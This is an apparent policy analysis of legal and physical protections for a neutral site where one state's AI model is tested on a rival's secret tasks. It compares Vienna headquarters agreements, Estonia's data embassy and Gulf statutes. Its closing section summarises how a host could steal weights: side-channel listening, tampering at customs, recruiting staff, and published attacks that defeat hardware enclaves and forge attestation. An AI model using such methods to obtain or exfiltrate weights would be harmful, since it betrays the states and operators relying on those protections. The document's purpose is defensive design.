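The digital form of the weights is a minor problem. The IAEA definition in section 1(n) lists records, correspondence, documents, manuscripts, pictures, films and sound recordings. It doesn't mention computer files, but the list is not exhaustive, and a file of numbers on a drive is plausibly a record. Encryption shouldn't change that. It is doubtful whether a copy in a chip's working memory also counts, because it disappears when the power goes off.

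Ownership matters more. The IAEA definition covers material "belonging to or held by" the agency, so A's weights would qualify while the site held them. The CTBTO agreement protects only the archives, records and documents "of the Commission". If A owned the file and each rival held one of the two keys to it, Austria could argue that the file didn't belong to the organisation. Section 16(b) protects property inside the building from search whoever owns it, so the argument would matter little there, but it could matter a great deal while the file was on its way from the airport.

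Neither text deals clearly with copying at a distance. If Austria reconstructed part of the weights from a chip's power use, it would have taken nothing from the building and opened no drive. The agreement should also forbid the host from keeping, using or sharing a copy, however it was made.

### Immunity from Austrian courts

Each organisation and its property are immune from every form of legal process unless the organisation waives immunity, and a waiver never extends to enforcement measures such as seizure (section 19 for the IAEA, section 24 for the CTBTO). The IAEA's immunity is somewhat wider. The government pointed out to the Nationalrat in 1958 that "property" in the IAEA agreement includes things the agency merely holds or administers, which is broader than the usual meaning in Austrian law. Chips lent to the agency by one of the rivals would therefore be protected too.

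A recent case shows how the clauses reinforce each other. In July 2019 a former employee sued the IAEA in Vienna for €10,916.43 and other remedies after her early retirement. The labour court dismissed the suit because section 19 gives the IAEA immunity. She then asked Austria's constitutional court to find that immunity unlawful, arguing that the international appeals available to her didn't amount to a fair trial. The court rejected her application because she had challenged too little of the agreement (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2021). Even without section 19, section 9(a) would still have barred serving court papers on the IAEA without its consent.

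The overlap is reassuring, but the case was easy for the IAEA. The plaintiff was an individual who wanted money, and the Austrian government argued against her. We can infer little from the case about what would happen if the government itself wanted something inside the building. The Verfassungsgerichtshof also never decided whether the immunity was compatible with the right to a fair trial, so someone could raise the question again.

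The immunity is strong enough to protect an AI site from Austrian courts. But the organisation shouldn't be able to waive it alone when a case concerns the rival states' secrets. The immunity also wouldn't cover the site's suppliers, and courts elsewhere could still give them orders.

### Stray signals and power data

Austria may not censor or intercept official communications to or from the IAEA (section 15) or the CTBTO (section 20). The CTBTO agreement explicitly covers computer-based communications and encryption, and it lets the organisation set up its own links without using an Austrian network (section 10(b)). These rules would adequately protect a monitoring feed or a verdict sent to the two capitals.

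However, computers also give off radio waves and sound that nobody intends as a message. An antenna or microphone in a flat across the street could record them without intercepting any official communication. The duty to protect the seat doesn't clearly cover this either, because it deals with intruders and disturbances, and someone listening from a flat neither enters the seat nor disturbs it.

The best argument in the existing texts against eavesdropping from nearby land is indirect. Austria must take reasonable steps to ensure that the use of nearby land doesn't obstruct the purposes of the seat (section 11 for the IAEA, section 18 for the CTBTO), and the parties must interpret each agreement in light of its primary purpose. If a site's purpose is secret testing, eavesdropping arguably obstructs it. An arbitrator might agree, but two rival states are unlikely to rely on this argument to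 protect their secrets.

The utilities clauses have a similar gap, because they protect the supply without covering the information that power use can reveal. Austria must use its powers to secure electricity, water and other services, and in a shortage it must treat the organisation's needs like those of essential government agencies (section 12 for the IAEA, section 19 for the CTBTO). An ordinary billing meter is far too slow to pick up the data that leaks through a chip's power use, but the power company could install a faster one outside the site, and the readings would be the company's records rather than part of the site's archives.

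Even infrequent readings of power or cooling water use would show when tests took place and roughly how much computing they needed. The utilities clauses also require the organisation, on request, to arrange access for workers who inspect or repair pipes and cables inside the seat. At an AI site, those workers would need an escort from each rival.

### Hardware in transit

Imports are fairly simple on the Austrian side. The IAEA's official equipment is exempt from customs duties and import restrictions (section 22(d)), and the CTBTO can bring equipment in and out as often as it likes (section 11). But neither agreement binds any other state, so if American chips need an American export licence, the evaluators would still have to get one.

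Protection is less consistent in transit. Under section 20 of the IAEA agreement, the agency's property is immune from search wherever it is. The CTBTO agreement protects property at the seat and the organisation's own vehicles from search (section 16(b)), but property elsewhere has immunity only from legal process, so servers in a hired lorry are less clearly protected. Both organisations can use sealed bags with the same status as diplomatic bags, but only for "correspondence and other official communications". An encrypted drive might well qualify, but a rack of servers probably wouldn't.

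Austrian legislators have previously treated transport differently from the premises. The Nationalrat committee that examined the Seibersdorf agreement wrote in its *Bericht des Außenpolitischen Ausschusses über die Regierungsvorlage* (1982) that transporting samples within Austria was fully subject to Austrian law. The committee was probably thinking of the safe carriage of radioactive material, and its statement didn't change the treaty. But a customs officer could use similar reasoning to justify opening a crate of servers.

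Journeys through other countries would need separate agreements. The IAEA has a general agreement on its privileges, which makes documents it owns or holds inviolable in states that accept the agreement (reproduced in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975). A new organisation would have no such agreement, so the rivals would have to fly directly to the host or negotiate with every country on the route.

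### Staff and inspectors

Officials of both organisations have immunity for what they say, write and do in their work, and they keep it after they leave, so an Austrian court couldn't make a former engineer describe a test. Only senior officials have the wider immunity of diplomats. The police could therefore arrest a junior engineer over a private matter, which might give the host some leverage. Locally recruited workers on hourly pay don't count as officials, and at an AI site these could include cleaners who know the building well.

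The original IAEA agreement guaranteed Austrian staff only a few benefits, such as tax exemption on their pay. It didn't guarantee them immunity for official acts, although the amended text that Austria's Constitutional Court quotes does. An AI evaluation site should guarantee that immunity to everyone who works there, whatever their nationality or contract.

The rules for permanent missions, whose members have diplomatic privileges, would suit inspectors from A and B best. Both agreements apply even if Austria has no diplomatic relations with the state concerned, so A's inspectors wouldn't automatically have to leave if Austria broke off relations with A. Austria could still expel an individual inspector through the usual diplomatic procedure. If the other state's inspectors stayed, they would be alone in the building until a replacement arrived. Testing should therefore stop whenever either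 side has no inspector on site.

### Emergency destruction

Neither agreement mentions a right to destroy equipment in an emergency. The organisation could probably create one through its own regulations, and nobody would object to erasing an encryption key. Burning or shredding drives is more difficult because it could be a fire hazard, which would bring in the Austrian authorities, and could damage a building that Austria owns.

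Destroying the machines could also be a crime. Austrian courts have jurisdiction over acts inside the seat, so an employee of A who destroyed machines that B had paid for might be prosecuted, depending on their immunity. The right would also belong to the organisation, whereas each rival wants to be able to use it without asking anyone.

### Disputes and termination

Three arbitrators decide disputes between Austria and either organisation. Each side appoints one and those two choose the third. Under section 51 of the IAEA agreement, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose the third if the two fail to agree within six months, but nobody can appoint an arbitrator for a side that never appoints its own. Section 55 of the CTBTO agreement allows an appointment in that case too, and excludes Austrians from the third seat. Forming a tribunal under that agreement could still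 take about nine months, because a reluctant party has six months to appoint its arbitrator and choosing the third could take three more.

Arbitration is too slow for an AI site, because a dispute about entry might last only an hour and a copied model can't be returned. The organisation's regulations prevail while a dispute about them is pending, but no similar rule requires officials to stay outside while arbitrators decide whether they may enter. A and B couldn't bring a case, since only the organisation and the host are parties.

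Austria can't cancel either agreement at will. Both end by mutual consent or when the organisation moves its seat out of Austria, and the CTBTO's also ends once the permanent organisation has held its first conference (section 52(e) for the IAEA, section 64 for the CTBTO). In its 1958 notes to the Nationalrat, the government said that the general grounds for ending a treaty under international law also apply. These terms would give an evaluation site reasonable stability, but the site would need more detailed rules for closing down. If the CTBTO leaves, it hands its premises back to the government (section 5). Rival states would want to be certain that nothing readable was left in an evaluation site before it was handed back.

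### What an AI site could copy and what it would have to add

The section numbers below refer to the main agreements. "Sufficient" means that a new agreement could copy the clause with little alteration.

| Subject | IAEA agreement | CTBTO agreement | For an AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the building | 2, 3, 7(a) | 2–8, 14(a) | Needs change |
| Law inside the seat | 7, 8 | 14, 15 | Sufficient, except for EU law |
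| Entry and emergencies | 9(a) | 16(a) | Needs change |
| Police protection | 10 | 17 | Sufficient in the IAEA version |
| Archives | 1(n), 21 | 16(c) | Needs change |
| Immunity from Austrian courts | 19, 20 | 16, 24 | Sufficient, except for waivers |
| Official communications | 15 | 10, 20 | Sufficient |
| Stray signals | None | None | Missing |
| Supply of power and water | 12 | 19 | Sufficient |
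| Power and cooling data | None | None | Missing |
| Import of equipment | 22(d) | 11, 25(d) | Sufficient |
| Hardware in transit | 15(b), 20 | 16(b), 20(b), 24 | Needs change |
| Staff and inspectors | 27–42, 48(c) | 32–52 | Needs change |
| Emergency destruction | None | None | Missing |
| Disputes | 51 | 55 | Needs change |
| Termination | 52(e) | 5, 64 | Needs change |

In plain words, the new clauses might read as follows:

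1. Host officials may enter rooms with secret material only if the director and both rivals agree. The same three must agree before the organisation waives any immunity that protects a rival's secrets.
2. Rescue crews may enter at once to save lives or fight a fire. The machines erase their keys first, and both rivals inspect the rooms afterwards.
3. Weights, test tasks, keys and records of tests are archives in every form, including in a chip's memory, whoever owns them.
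4. The host will not collect signals from the site, including radio waves, sound, heat and power use, and will act against anyone else who does so on its territory. It will not keep, use or pass on anything obtained in this way.
5. Utility companies may record only the monthly totals they need for billing. The site chooses its own builders and repair crews, and both rivals supervise them.
6. Sealed containers for the site have the status of diplomatic bags, whatever their size. If the host suspects a container, it may send it back but may not open or scan it.
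7. Each rival may erase its own data or destroy the storage devices that hold it at any time, using methods that the host's fire authorities have approved in advance. Nobody may prosecute the people who do this.
8. Everyone who works at the site has immunity for official acts, including local staff. Testing stops if either rival has no inspector there.
9. Either rival may bring a dispute to a standing arbitrator, who decides within three days. Host officials stay outside until then, except to save lives or fight a fire.
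10. If the agreement ends, all protections continue until both rivals confirm that they have cleared the machines.

Some of these clauses might burden Austria beyond the AI site, because it must offer the IAEA and the CTBTO any better terms it grants another intergovernmental organisation on a similar matter (section 49(c) of the IAEA agreement, section 63(b) of the CTBTO agreement). A clause on model weights would probably not affect either organisation. But if Austria let the AI site bring in sealed containers of any size, both could ask for the same right.

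## What legal form could the site take?

Someone has to sign the host-country agreement and hold the immunities it grants. In Vienna, an international organisation does this, and it can make treaties, own property and refuse a court summons in its own name. States A and B, the Prover and the Verifier in the power-grid example, may not want to create an organisation just to test a few AI models a year. They could instead place the site inside an existing organisation, run it as a joint diplomatic mission, or set up a temporary site under a special agreement with the host.

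The site's legal form largely determines who can waive its immunity. A waiver lets the host country's courts exercise jurisdiction over the site, so anyone who wants its secrets has a reason to pressure whoever can grant one.

| Form | Who holds the immunity | Who can waive it | Who signs with the host | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty body | The body | Whoever its founding treaty names | The body, after A and B have founded it | At least two years |
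| Unit of an existing organisation | The organisation | The organisation, usually through its head | The organisation | One to two years |
| Joint diplomatic mission | A and B | Each state for its own staff and files | A and B | About a year |
| Temporary site | Probably A and B | Whoever the special agreement names | A and B | Six months to a year |

The times are rough estimates, counted from when A and B have agreed on what to test. They don't include the time to build and inspect the site.

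### An organisation, new or existing

A new body's founding treaty could give A and B one vote each and require both votes for any waiver. No director or outside member could then let the host in. But if the same rule covered every decision, either state could stop the body from hiring an engineer or paying its electricity bill, so A and B would probably want a neutral chair to decide routine matters. A new body is also slow to set up, because it needs both a founding treaty and an agreement with the host, and parliaments might have to approve both.

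A unit of an existing organisation needs only an agreement with the host, which can be short. The Austrian Federal Government's text for a NATO liaison office has 18 articles. As a Western military alliance, NATO couldn't run a neutral site, but the text shows how the form works. Austria recognises NATO as the legal person (Article 2), and the office has immunity as part of NATO. The head of the office decides whether Austrian officials may enter (Article 3), while NATO decides whether to waive immunity (Article 5). Even documents that the office only holds are inviolable, wherever they are (Article 4), as at the IAEA.

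The terms are weaker than the IAEA's in several ways. Austrian authorities may serve court papers at the office, and the two sides must settle disputes over the agreement through diplomacy unless they both choose another method. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice. That is probably long enough to wipe the computers at an AI site, but a host could threaten to give notice whenever it wanted a concession.

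The waiver clause would need the most work. NATO must waive immunity if keeping it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm NATO's own interests (Article 16). Suppose an Austrian prosecutor investigates a theft at the AI site and asks for the test records. The organisation might decide that handing them over would not harm its own interests, even though it would expose B's tasks. The host-country agreement should therefore require both rivals to agree to such a waiver. An internal rule would be weaker because Austria could say it had relied on the director's word.

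A draft agreement from the Austrian Parliament covers an anti-corruption academy that Interpol, the international police organisation, planned to run as one of its departments. Two of its clauses could be useful for an AI site. Article 21 lets either party ask the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which organises arbitrations between states, to immediately appoint an arbitrator to consider temporary protective measures. This would be much quicker than forming a tribunal under the main Vienna agreements, which can take months, but A and B still couldn't bring a case themselves. Article 23 lets Austria extend the agreement to other Interpol departments through a supplement. An organisation with a similar clause could add an AI site without renegotiating the whole agreement.

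Finding a suitable organisation is harder. A and B would both have to belong to it, and its other members would have to accept a unit whose work they couldn't see. They might reasonably ask why their organisation should take the blame if something leaked.

### An embassy for a server room

A joint diplomatic mission looks simpler, because the rules already exist. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects an embassy's premises, communications and archives from the host, as the Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel described at Davos in January 2026 (Digital Watch, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, 2026). A and B probably already have embassies in the host's capital. They could rent a building together, register it as a mission and appoint diplomats to run it.

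It is doubtful whether the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations would protect a building full of servers. When Estonia wanted to keep government data abroad, it decided not to rely on the convention. "Estonia didn't want to be the first to go to court" over the point, Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Estonia instead negotiated a special treaty with Luxembourg to set up what is usually called a data embassy.

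The treaty's preamble states that the Vienna Convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data. The Luxembourg government added in its commentary for parliament, reproduced in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the convention does not apply to it, although the treaty borrows heavily from the convention. This is only the two governments' view, but a host that wanted to enter a joint mission's premises could cite it.

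Diplomatic law would also not protect A and B from each other. It prevents the host from opening A's files, but it was never meant to govern a building where a rival state's inspectors work near those files. A and B would need a separate agreement for that, and the host would have to accept parts of it. That agreement would amount to a special treaty, so the joint mission would save little time.

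### What Estonia's treaty protects

Estonia chose ten datasets for backup in Luxembourg, including its population register, land register and court files, according to e-Estonia (2020). If an attack disabled the government's computers at home, the country would still have these records. The treaty between the two countries covers a dedicated room that Estonia rents from Luxembourg. Estonia owns the equipment in it.

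No Luxembourg official may enter the room without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative (Article 3). Officials can presume approval in an emergency, much as they can at the CTBTO. Luxembourg must protect the room to the same standard as it protects itself (Article 4), which according to the commentary means NATO's standards for physical security. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process (Article 5).

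Article 6 of Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg is the most useful for an AI site, because it makes all the data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room part of Estonia's archives. This settles whether computer files count as archives, which the older Vienna agreements leave open. If state A had such a treaty, its stored weights would clearly be inviolable. The article also bars Luxembourg from compromising the confidentiality of the site's communications, though it does not mention stray radio waves or power readings.

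The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg has gaps that matter little to Estonia but would matter at an AI site. It gives no immunity to individuals, so a Luxembourg court could summon an engineer who had worked in the room it covers. Luxembourg is also the landlord, and its state computing centre is the authority responsible for the agreement. Estonia can accept this because Luxembourg is a friendly state with no obvious reason to spy on it.

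Estonia's data embassy treaty with Luxembourg keeps Luxembourg's officials out of the data embassy, but no clause replaces Luxembourg's law with Estonia's inside it. The treaty itself is subject to international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's own laws where they apply (Article 8). The arrangement is therefore more limited than the common description of a data embassy as foreign data under its owner's law.

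Either state can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, compared with six months in the two Austrian texts. Once the treaty ends, Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it can't identify one, it must protect the data as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears (Article 10). The drafters evidently considered that Estonia's government might be in exile or that two groups might claim to be the government. An AI site would need the same protection in case the agreement between A and B collapsed.

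A special agreement can take more than a year, even when two friendly EU members are arranging a single rented room. Estonia and Luxembourg started work on their project in 2015, signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2016 and signed the treaty in June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament held its first vote that November, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), and the government expected the centre to open in early 2018.

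No court or arbitrator appears to have ruled on the treaty, and no Luxembourg authority appears to have tried to enter the room against Estonia's wishes. Monaco copied the idea and opened its own e-embassy in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. These arrangements are good evidence that a state will grant such protections to a friendly government, but weak evidence that the protections would hold if the host or a powerful ally badly wanted something in the room.

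### Why two rivals are harder to protect than one state

Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory by combining tailored international law with new technology. Her main example is Estonia's data embassy (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026). The argument is persuasive for Estonia, which controls the equipment, the data and access to the room. Estonia can make every decision alone because nobody else has secrets there.

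Entry to an AI site would need the consent of both states, so either could keep people out. For example, if state B suspected that state A had swapped the model, A could refuse to let an outside expert see the machine. A and B would have to agree in advance on inspections that neither can refuse.

Inviolable archives create a similar problem. If the weights count as A's archives, B's inspectors have no right to examine them, and A could demand its drives back halfway through a test. Each state would have to waive part of its immunity towards the other while keeping all of it towards the host. For example, A could agree to let the machine compute the cryptographic commitment for its weights and to leave its drives in the building until the verdict is out.

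Some files would belong to neither state alone. A full record of the test would contain B's tasks and the answers A's model gave, so reading it would show A the tasks and show B more than the agreed verdict. Estonia's treaty has no category for such a file. An agreement for an AI site could define it as a joint archive that neither state may open or remove without the other, and require the site to delete it by a fixed date.

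Applying the owner's law, as some newer legal models do, would not settle these questions, because A's and B's laws could conflict. For example, A might require its citizens to report anything they learn about foreign cyber weapons, and B's tasks are such weapons. The site would need its own short rulebook that overrides both countries' laws inside the building, and both governments would have to promise not to punish staff for following it.

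### A temporary site

A and B might prefer to begin with one test, perhaps of an older model whose loss would matter little to either. For that, they could sign a special agreement with the host that protects one building for a few months. The agreement would name the building and the people allowed inside, and it could give A and B joint control over entry without creating an organisation.

The Interpol draft contains a small version of this idea. With the government's agreement, offices and conference rooms that the academy uses for its meetings temporarily become part of its protected seat (Article 3). The draft also gives official visitors immunity for what they say and do in their duties and makes their documents inviolable (Article 17). Server rooms and tests don't clearly fit a provision written for conference rooms and meetings, so a special agreement should state that it covers both.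 The method is simple, and Austria has been willing to put it in a treaty text.

A temporary site has some security advantages. A hostile intelligence service would have less time to prepare, and A and B would learn how the host behaves before risking anything valuable. But a temporary site saves little on the most expensive preparations. Inspectors still have to check the whole building and every machine, and they might have to repeat the work for the next test. The legal protection must also last until both rivals have cleared the machines, so the agreement shouldn't simply expire on a fixed date.

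This seems the best form for a first attempt. If A and B went on to test several models a year, a permanent body would make more sense, and they could write its founding treaty with some experience of what had gone wrong.

### Host statutes in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Some governments have tried to allow foreign data centres without a separate treaty for each. In Bahrain, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* gives a foreign customer's home state exclusive jurisdiction over the content the customer stores in a designated data centre (English translation, Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018). The customer may be a company or a government, and the content includes software, data and the results of computations. The cabinet chooses which states and data centres qualify.

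The decree would be quick to use, but it protects much less than Estonia's treaty. It does not mention entry to the building or immunity for staff. If a foreign court orders a provider to hand over data, the provider must inform Bahrain's Attorney General and supply a copy of the order, so the host would learn something about any dispute. The cabinet can also remove a state from the list, and the protection then lasts only 120 more days.

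The larger problem for A and B is that the law treats each file as having one owner. Suppose A's model answers B's tasks in a Bahraini data centre. The record of its answers is the result of a computation, but it also contains B's tasks. If A counts as the customer that obtained the result, A's courts could order the provider to disclose the record. Once the order was final, the Bahraini authorities would have to enforce it on request. A and B could try to avoid this by storing everything through a joint company in another country that Bahrain has listed, but that country's courts would then have exclusive jurisdiction, exposing A and B to a further government.

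A data centre operator may also have obligations to the state where it has its headquarters, which can claim jurisdiction over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American companies operate 48% of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. If A or B is the United States, a commercial cloud is therefore often a poor choice, whatever protections the host's statute provides.

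Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator CST (2025) put out for consultation in April and May 2025, offers three kinds of "hub". CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), an overview by a law firm, sets out how they differ:

- A private hub serves one foreign government under that government's law. It requires a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia and comes with immunities like those of diplomats.
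- An extended hub works similarly, but an outside operator runs it, and the draft is less clear about which immunities apply.
- A virtual hub is closest to Bahrain's model. A Saudi-registered provider stores customers' data under the law of the customers' home state.

A private hub has the strongest protection, but it doesn't suit two rivals. It hosts only data belonging to the guest state, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, so it's unclear whether A's hub could host B's tasks. Two neighbouring hubs wouldn't help much, because the weights and the tasks have to be on the same machine.

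The Saudi cabinet could also end the arrangement to protect national security, or if the guest state no longer had diplomatic relations with Saudi Arabia. The Vienna headquarters agreements are safer in this respect because they apply even to states that have no relations with Austria. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that local authorities could intervene in a private hub during emergencies. The draft has not become law, according to CMS's undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

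No legal form would protect the site from a war in the region. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* recounts how drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, stalling businesses that depended on them.

### The World Economic Forum's framework

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), produced with the consultancy Bain, is the most ambitious attempt to standardise these arrangements. It is mainly about countries that lack the land, energy or money to build enough data centres at home. It compares treaty-based premises like Estonia's, which offer strong inviolability, with host statutes like Bahrain's, which governments can implement faster. On that comparison, a treaty suits A and B better, because a few months' delay would do them much less harm than a stolen model.

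Under the framework, states would build trust in five areas: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. Several of its suggestions would suit an AI site. The agreement should strictly define any host request for data access, and the site should log each one. A joint commission could regularly review monitoring data and audit results. The guest state should be able to use end-to-end encryption without giving any intermediary a key. According to the paper, "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections", which is a good reason not to rely on a treaty without cameras and inspectors.

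However, the framework assumes that the guest and the host trust each other, and it suggests starting with political allies. It offers little guidance for two guests who distrust each other. The paper also describes the newer models as offering computing for non-sensitive data, whereas A and B would bring some of their most sensitive files.

### What Austria, Switzerland and Singapore could accept

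Austria has the clearest record. It hosts full treaty organisations and has drafted terms for units of existing ones, and the Interpol text shows that it can treat temporary premises as part of a protected seat. These precedents all involve an organisation, so a temporary site held directly by A and B would be new. Austria could agree to such a site by treaty, though the government would probably find the arrangement easier to defend in parliament if an organisation it already hosts were the formal tenant.

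Switzerland has shown more interest in hosting foreign data. Fasel called "digital embassy" something of a misnomer, but he supported a common framework for such sites, like a Vienna Convention. He cited Switzerland's neutrality and stability as reasons to choose it. However, he was describing a service for individual governments. A site shared by two rivals would need a different agreement, which he did not offer.

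Nothing in international law prevents Singapore from accepting any of the four forms either, but Singapore's courts apply a treaty only once domestic legislation gives it effect. A and B should therefore make sure that legislation is in force before any weights or tasks arrive.

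## How could the host state attack the site?

The host state will have reasons to want the material inside the site, whatever the site's legal form. Most plausible hosts have no leading AI model of their own, so state A's weights would save them years of work and a great deal of money. The host may also want state B's tasks, because its own power grid may run the software those tasks attack, and officials could justify copying them to themselves as a way to protect their citizens.

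A neutral state caught stealing would anger two powerful countries and might never host anything sensitive again, so it would prefer methods that are quiet, easy to deny and, if possible, legal. The table sorts these methods by the access they need and includes an assessment of each against agreements like the two in Vienna.

| Access | Act | Breach of the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the walls | Recording radio waves, sound or power use | Not clearly |
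| Outside the walls | Intercepting official communications | Yes |
| Through services | Hiding a device during a repair | Yes |
| Through services | Opening a crate of servers at customs | Yes on the IAEA's terms, less clearly on the CTBTO's |
| Through services | Cutting the power | Yes, if deliberate |
| Through people | Approaching an employee | Not clearly, until the employee hands over protected material |
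| Through people | Refusing an inspector a visa | Usually |
| Through people | Expelling an inspector | No, if the host follows diplomatic procedure |
| By force | Entering without consent | Yes, except in some emergencies |
| By force | Seizing machines or drives | Yes |

### Listening from outside

The host could record the site's stray signals and power use without an accomplice and without leaving a trace in the building. A metal-lined room weakens radio signals and thick walls weaken sound, but doors, pipes and cables are hard to seal, and a working shield may start to leak within months. The rivals would have to keep testing the shield from outside, on land the host controls.

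The site could keep its power use from revealing when tests take place by running meaningless work on idle chips. Suppose the machines draw 100 kilowatts at full load and would otherwise average 20. Keeping them at full load all year would use about 700,000 extra kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly €105,000 at 15 cents each, a small sum compared with the cost of a leading AI model. Small, fast variations in power use could still leak data, so the site would also need batteries or filters between its chips and the grid.

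Even if the site encrypts its network traffic, the host state can see how much data leaves the building and when. If the site has a network link at all, it could pad the traffic with random data so that the amount never changes. But inspectors would then find it harder to spot stolen weights, because most of the traffic would be random data.

The rivals' own sensors could also leak information. Harack and colleagues discuss this risk for data centres whose location a state wants to hide, and suggest sensors with lower accuracy and coarser timing. At a neutral site, such sensors would also reveal less if the host tapped their signals, but they might miss a brief intrusion.

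### Getting in through services

Every building needs electricians, plumbers and cleaners, and each visit gives the host a chance to hide something inside. The rivals can search these workers and send an escort from each side, but fewer visits would be better. For sealed data centres in shipping containers, Harack and colleagues suggest planning for some hardware failures, so that the system keeps working without immediate repairs. A neutral site could likewise install spare machines and save its repairs for a few fixed dates a year. Emergencies such as a burst pipe would still require unscheduled visits, and the host might cause one by raising the water pressure.

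The host could tamper with the servers at customs, before cameras are watching them. Escorts and seals help prevent this, and so does random selection. Suppose ten identical servers arrive and the host has altered one. Inspectors dismantle three at random, then randomly choose one of the other seven to run the test. They have a 30% chance of dismantling the altered server, while the host has only a 10% chance that the test runs on it. A host that tried this with every delivery would be three times as likely to be caught as to succeed. But the inspectors would probably miss a change inside a chip.

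The host could also cut the power. If that triggered the automatic wipe, it would ruin the test without giving the host any secrets. The outage might also give a repair crew a reason to come in. A generator with a few weeks of fuel would deal with most of this, although someone would have to inspect the fuel lorries.

### What a visitor could do to an enclave

If the host's technician reaches a machine, the enclave is the last barrier. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three physical attacks that make it look weak.

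| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon and AMD server processors with older (DDR4) memory | About $50 | Physical |
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Physical |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5 server processors with newer (DDR5) memory; also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing | Under $1,000 | Physical |

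A dishonest cloud provider, or an insider with limited physical access, could use Battering RAM to defeat attestation and plant a back door in a protected program, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* matters more for a neutral site because it concerns newer machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from an Intel system officially rated fully trusted. They could then run work on AI chips with no enclave protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. With such a key, the host could trick both rivals into releasing their own keys.

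Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, whereas they bought theirs second-hand. The higher price would hardly have stopped a state. Their finding that hobbyists could do this is more worrying, because it means the host would need one trained technician and some time alone with the machine rather than a specialised laboratory.

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel, AMD and Arm replied to Battering RAM that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. According to SecurityWeek, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix Battering RAM. This answer is reasonable for most cloud customers, who mainly fear hackers, but it is not much use to two states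 whose host may be the attacker.

A proper fix would require new hardware. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix. An older Intel enclave for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is, so for now researchers propose checking its location too. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from the data centre's owner. It assumes the owner is honest, because the owner would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack on the machines its customers use. That is plausible for a cloud company, but a government might think one stolen model worth the risk, especially if it didn't expect to be caught.

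Sakurai's scheme would suit a neutral site better, because any organisation can use it to sign the unique identification number of each processor it manages. A and B could both sign the processors that their inspectors had checked, and release their keys only to those processors. The host then couldn't divert the keys to a machine in its own laboratory, even if it had stolen that machine's attestation key. The extra check took only a few milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. But the scheme assumes that no attacker can touch the approved machines or tamper with them before delivery, so it can't replace guards and cameras.

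The rivals could also put each server in a tamper-proof case, but Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design such cases. Harack and colleagues propose using several independent hardware keys in parallel. They think a state might well steal one key, given enough time, but that breaking several without setting off an alarm would be much harder. That seems right, provided the keys don't all depend on the same processor.

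### Recruiting staff and keeping inspectors out

The host could recruit site staff, for example by offering an engineer money or hinting at trouble over a visa. It knows a lot about the people who live on its territory, including their debts, their residence permits and where their partners work. If nobody may enter the server room without someone from each rival, one recruit can't do much there alone, but they could still describe the guards' rota or give the date of the next delivery. Staff also need a safe way to report an approach from the host. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but how well they work depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

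B could mix a few fake flaws into its tasks. If someone later tried to exploit one, B would know that the tasks had leaked. It still wouldn't know whether to blame the host, A or one of its own people.

Even without stealing anything, the host can obstruct the site by refusing people entry to the country. The United States has done this as host of the United Nations. Under the 1947 headquarters agreement, it must not impede the travel of people with UN business and must issue their visas promptly, but it claims an exception for national security. In 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva. In 2025 it denied visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and much of his delegation, and Abbas addressed the Assembly by video. The United States openly refused these visas,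 but whether it did so legally is disputed.

Inspectors have to examine seals in person. If testing has to stop whenever one rival has no inspector on site, the host could stop every test by refusing visas to one side. The host should therefore issue visas lasting several years to an agreed pool of inspectors before any secrets arrive, though it could still expel them without giving a reason.

The rivals can't reasonably ask the host to give up these powers, because it needs them to keep spies out. Austria's current government has refused 63 visas and expelled eight Russian diplomats, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). Foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger presented this as part of a tougher policy on espionage. She also said that three antenna installations on the Russian embassy were gone, which would matter to any site within their range.

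### Entry and seizure by force

If the host sent in soldiers, the rivals would know within minutes and the machines would start erasing their keys, so force is a poor way to steal secrets. It is a danger mainly when the host no longer cares what one or both rivals think, for example during a war or after a change of government. The host might also want the hardware, because advanced AI chips are expensive and some countries can't buy them freely.

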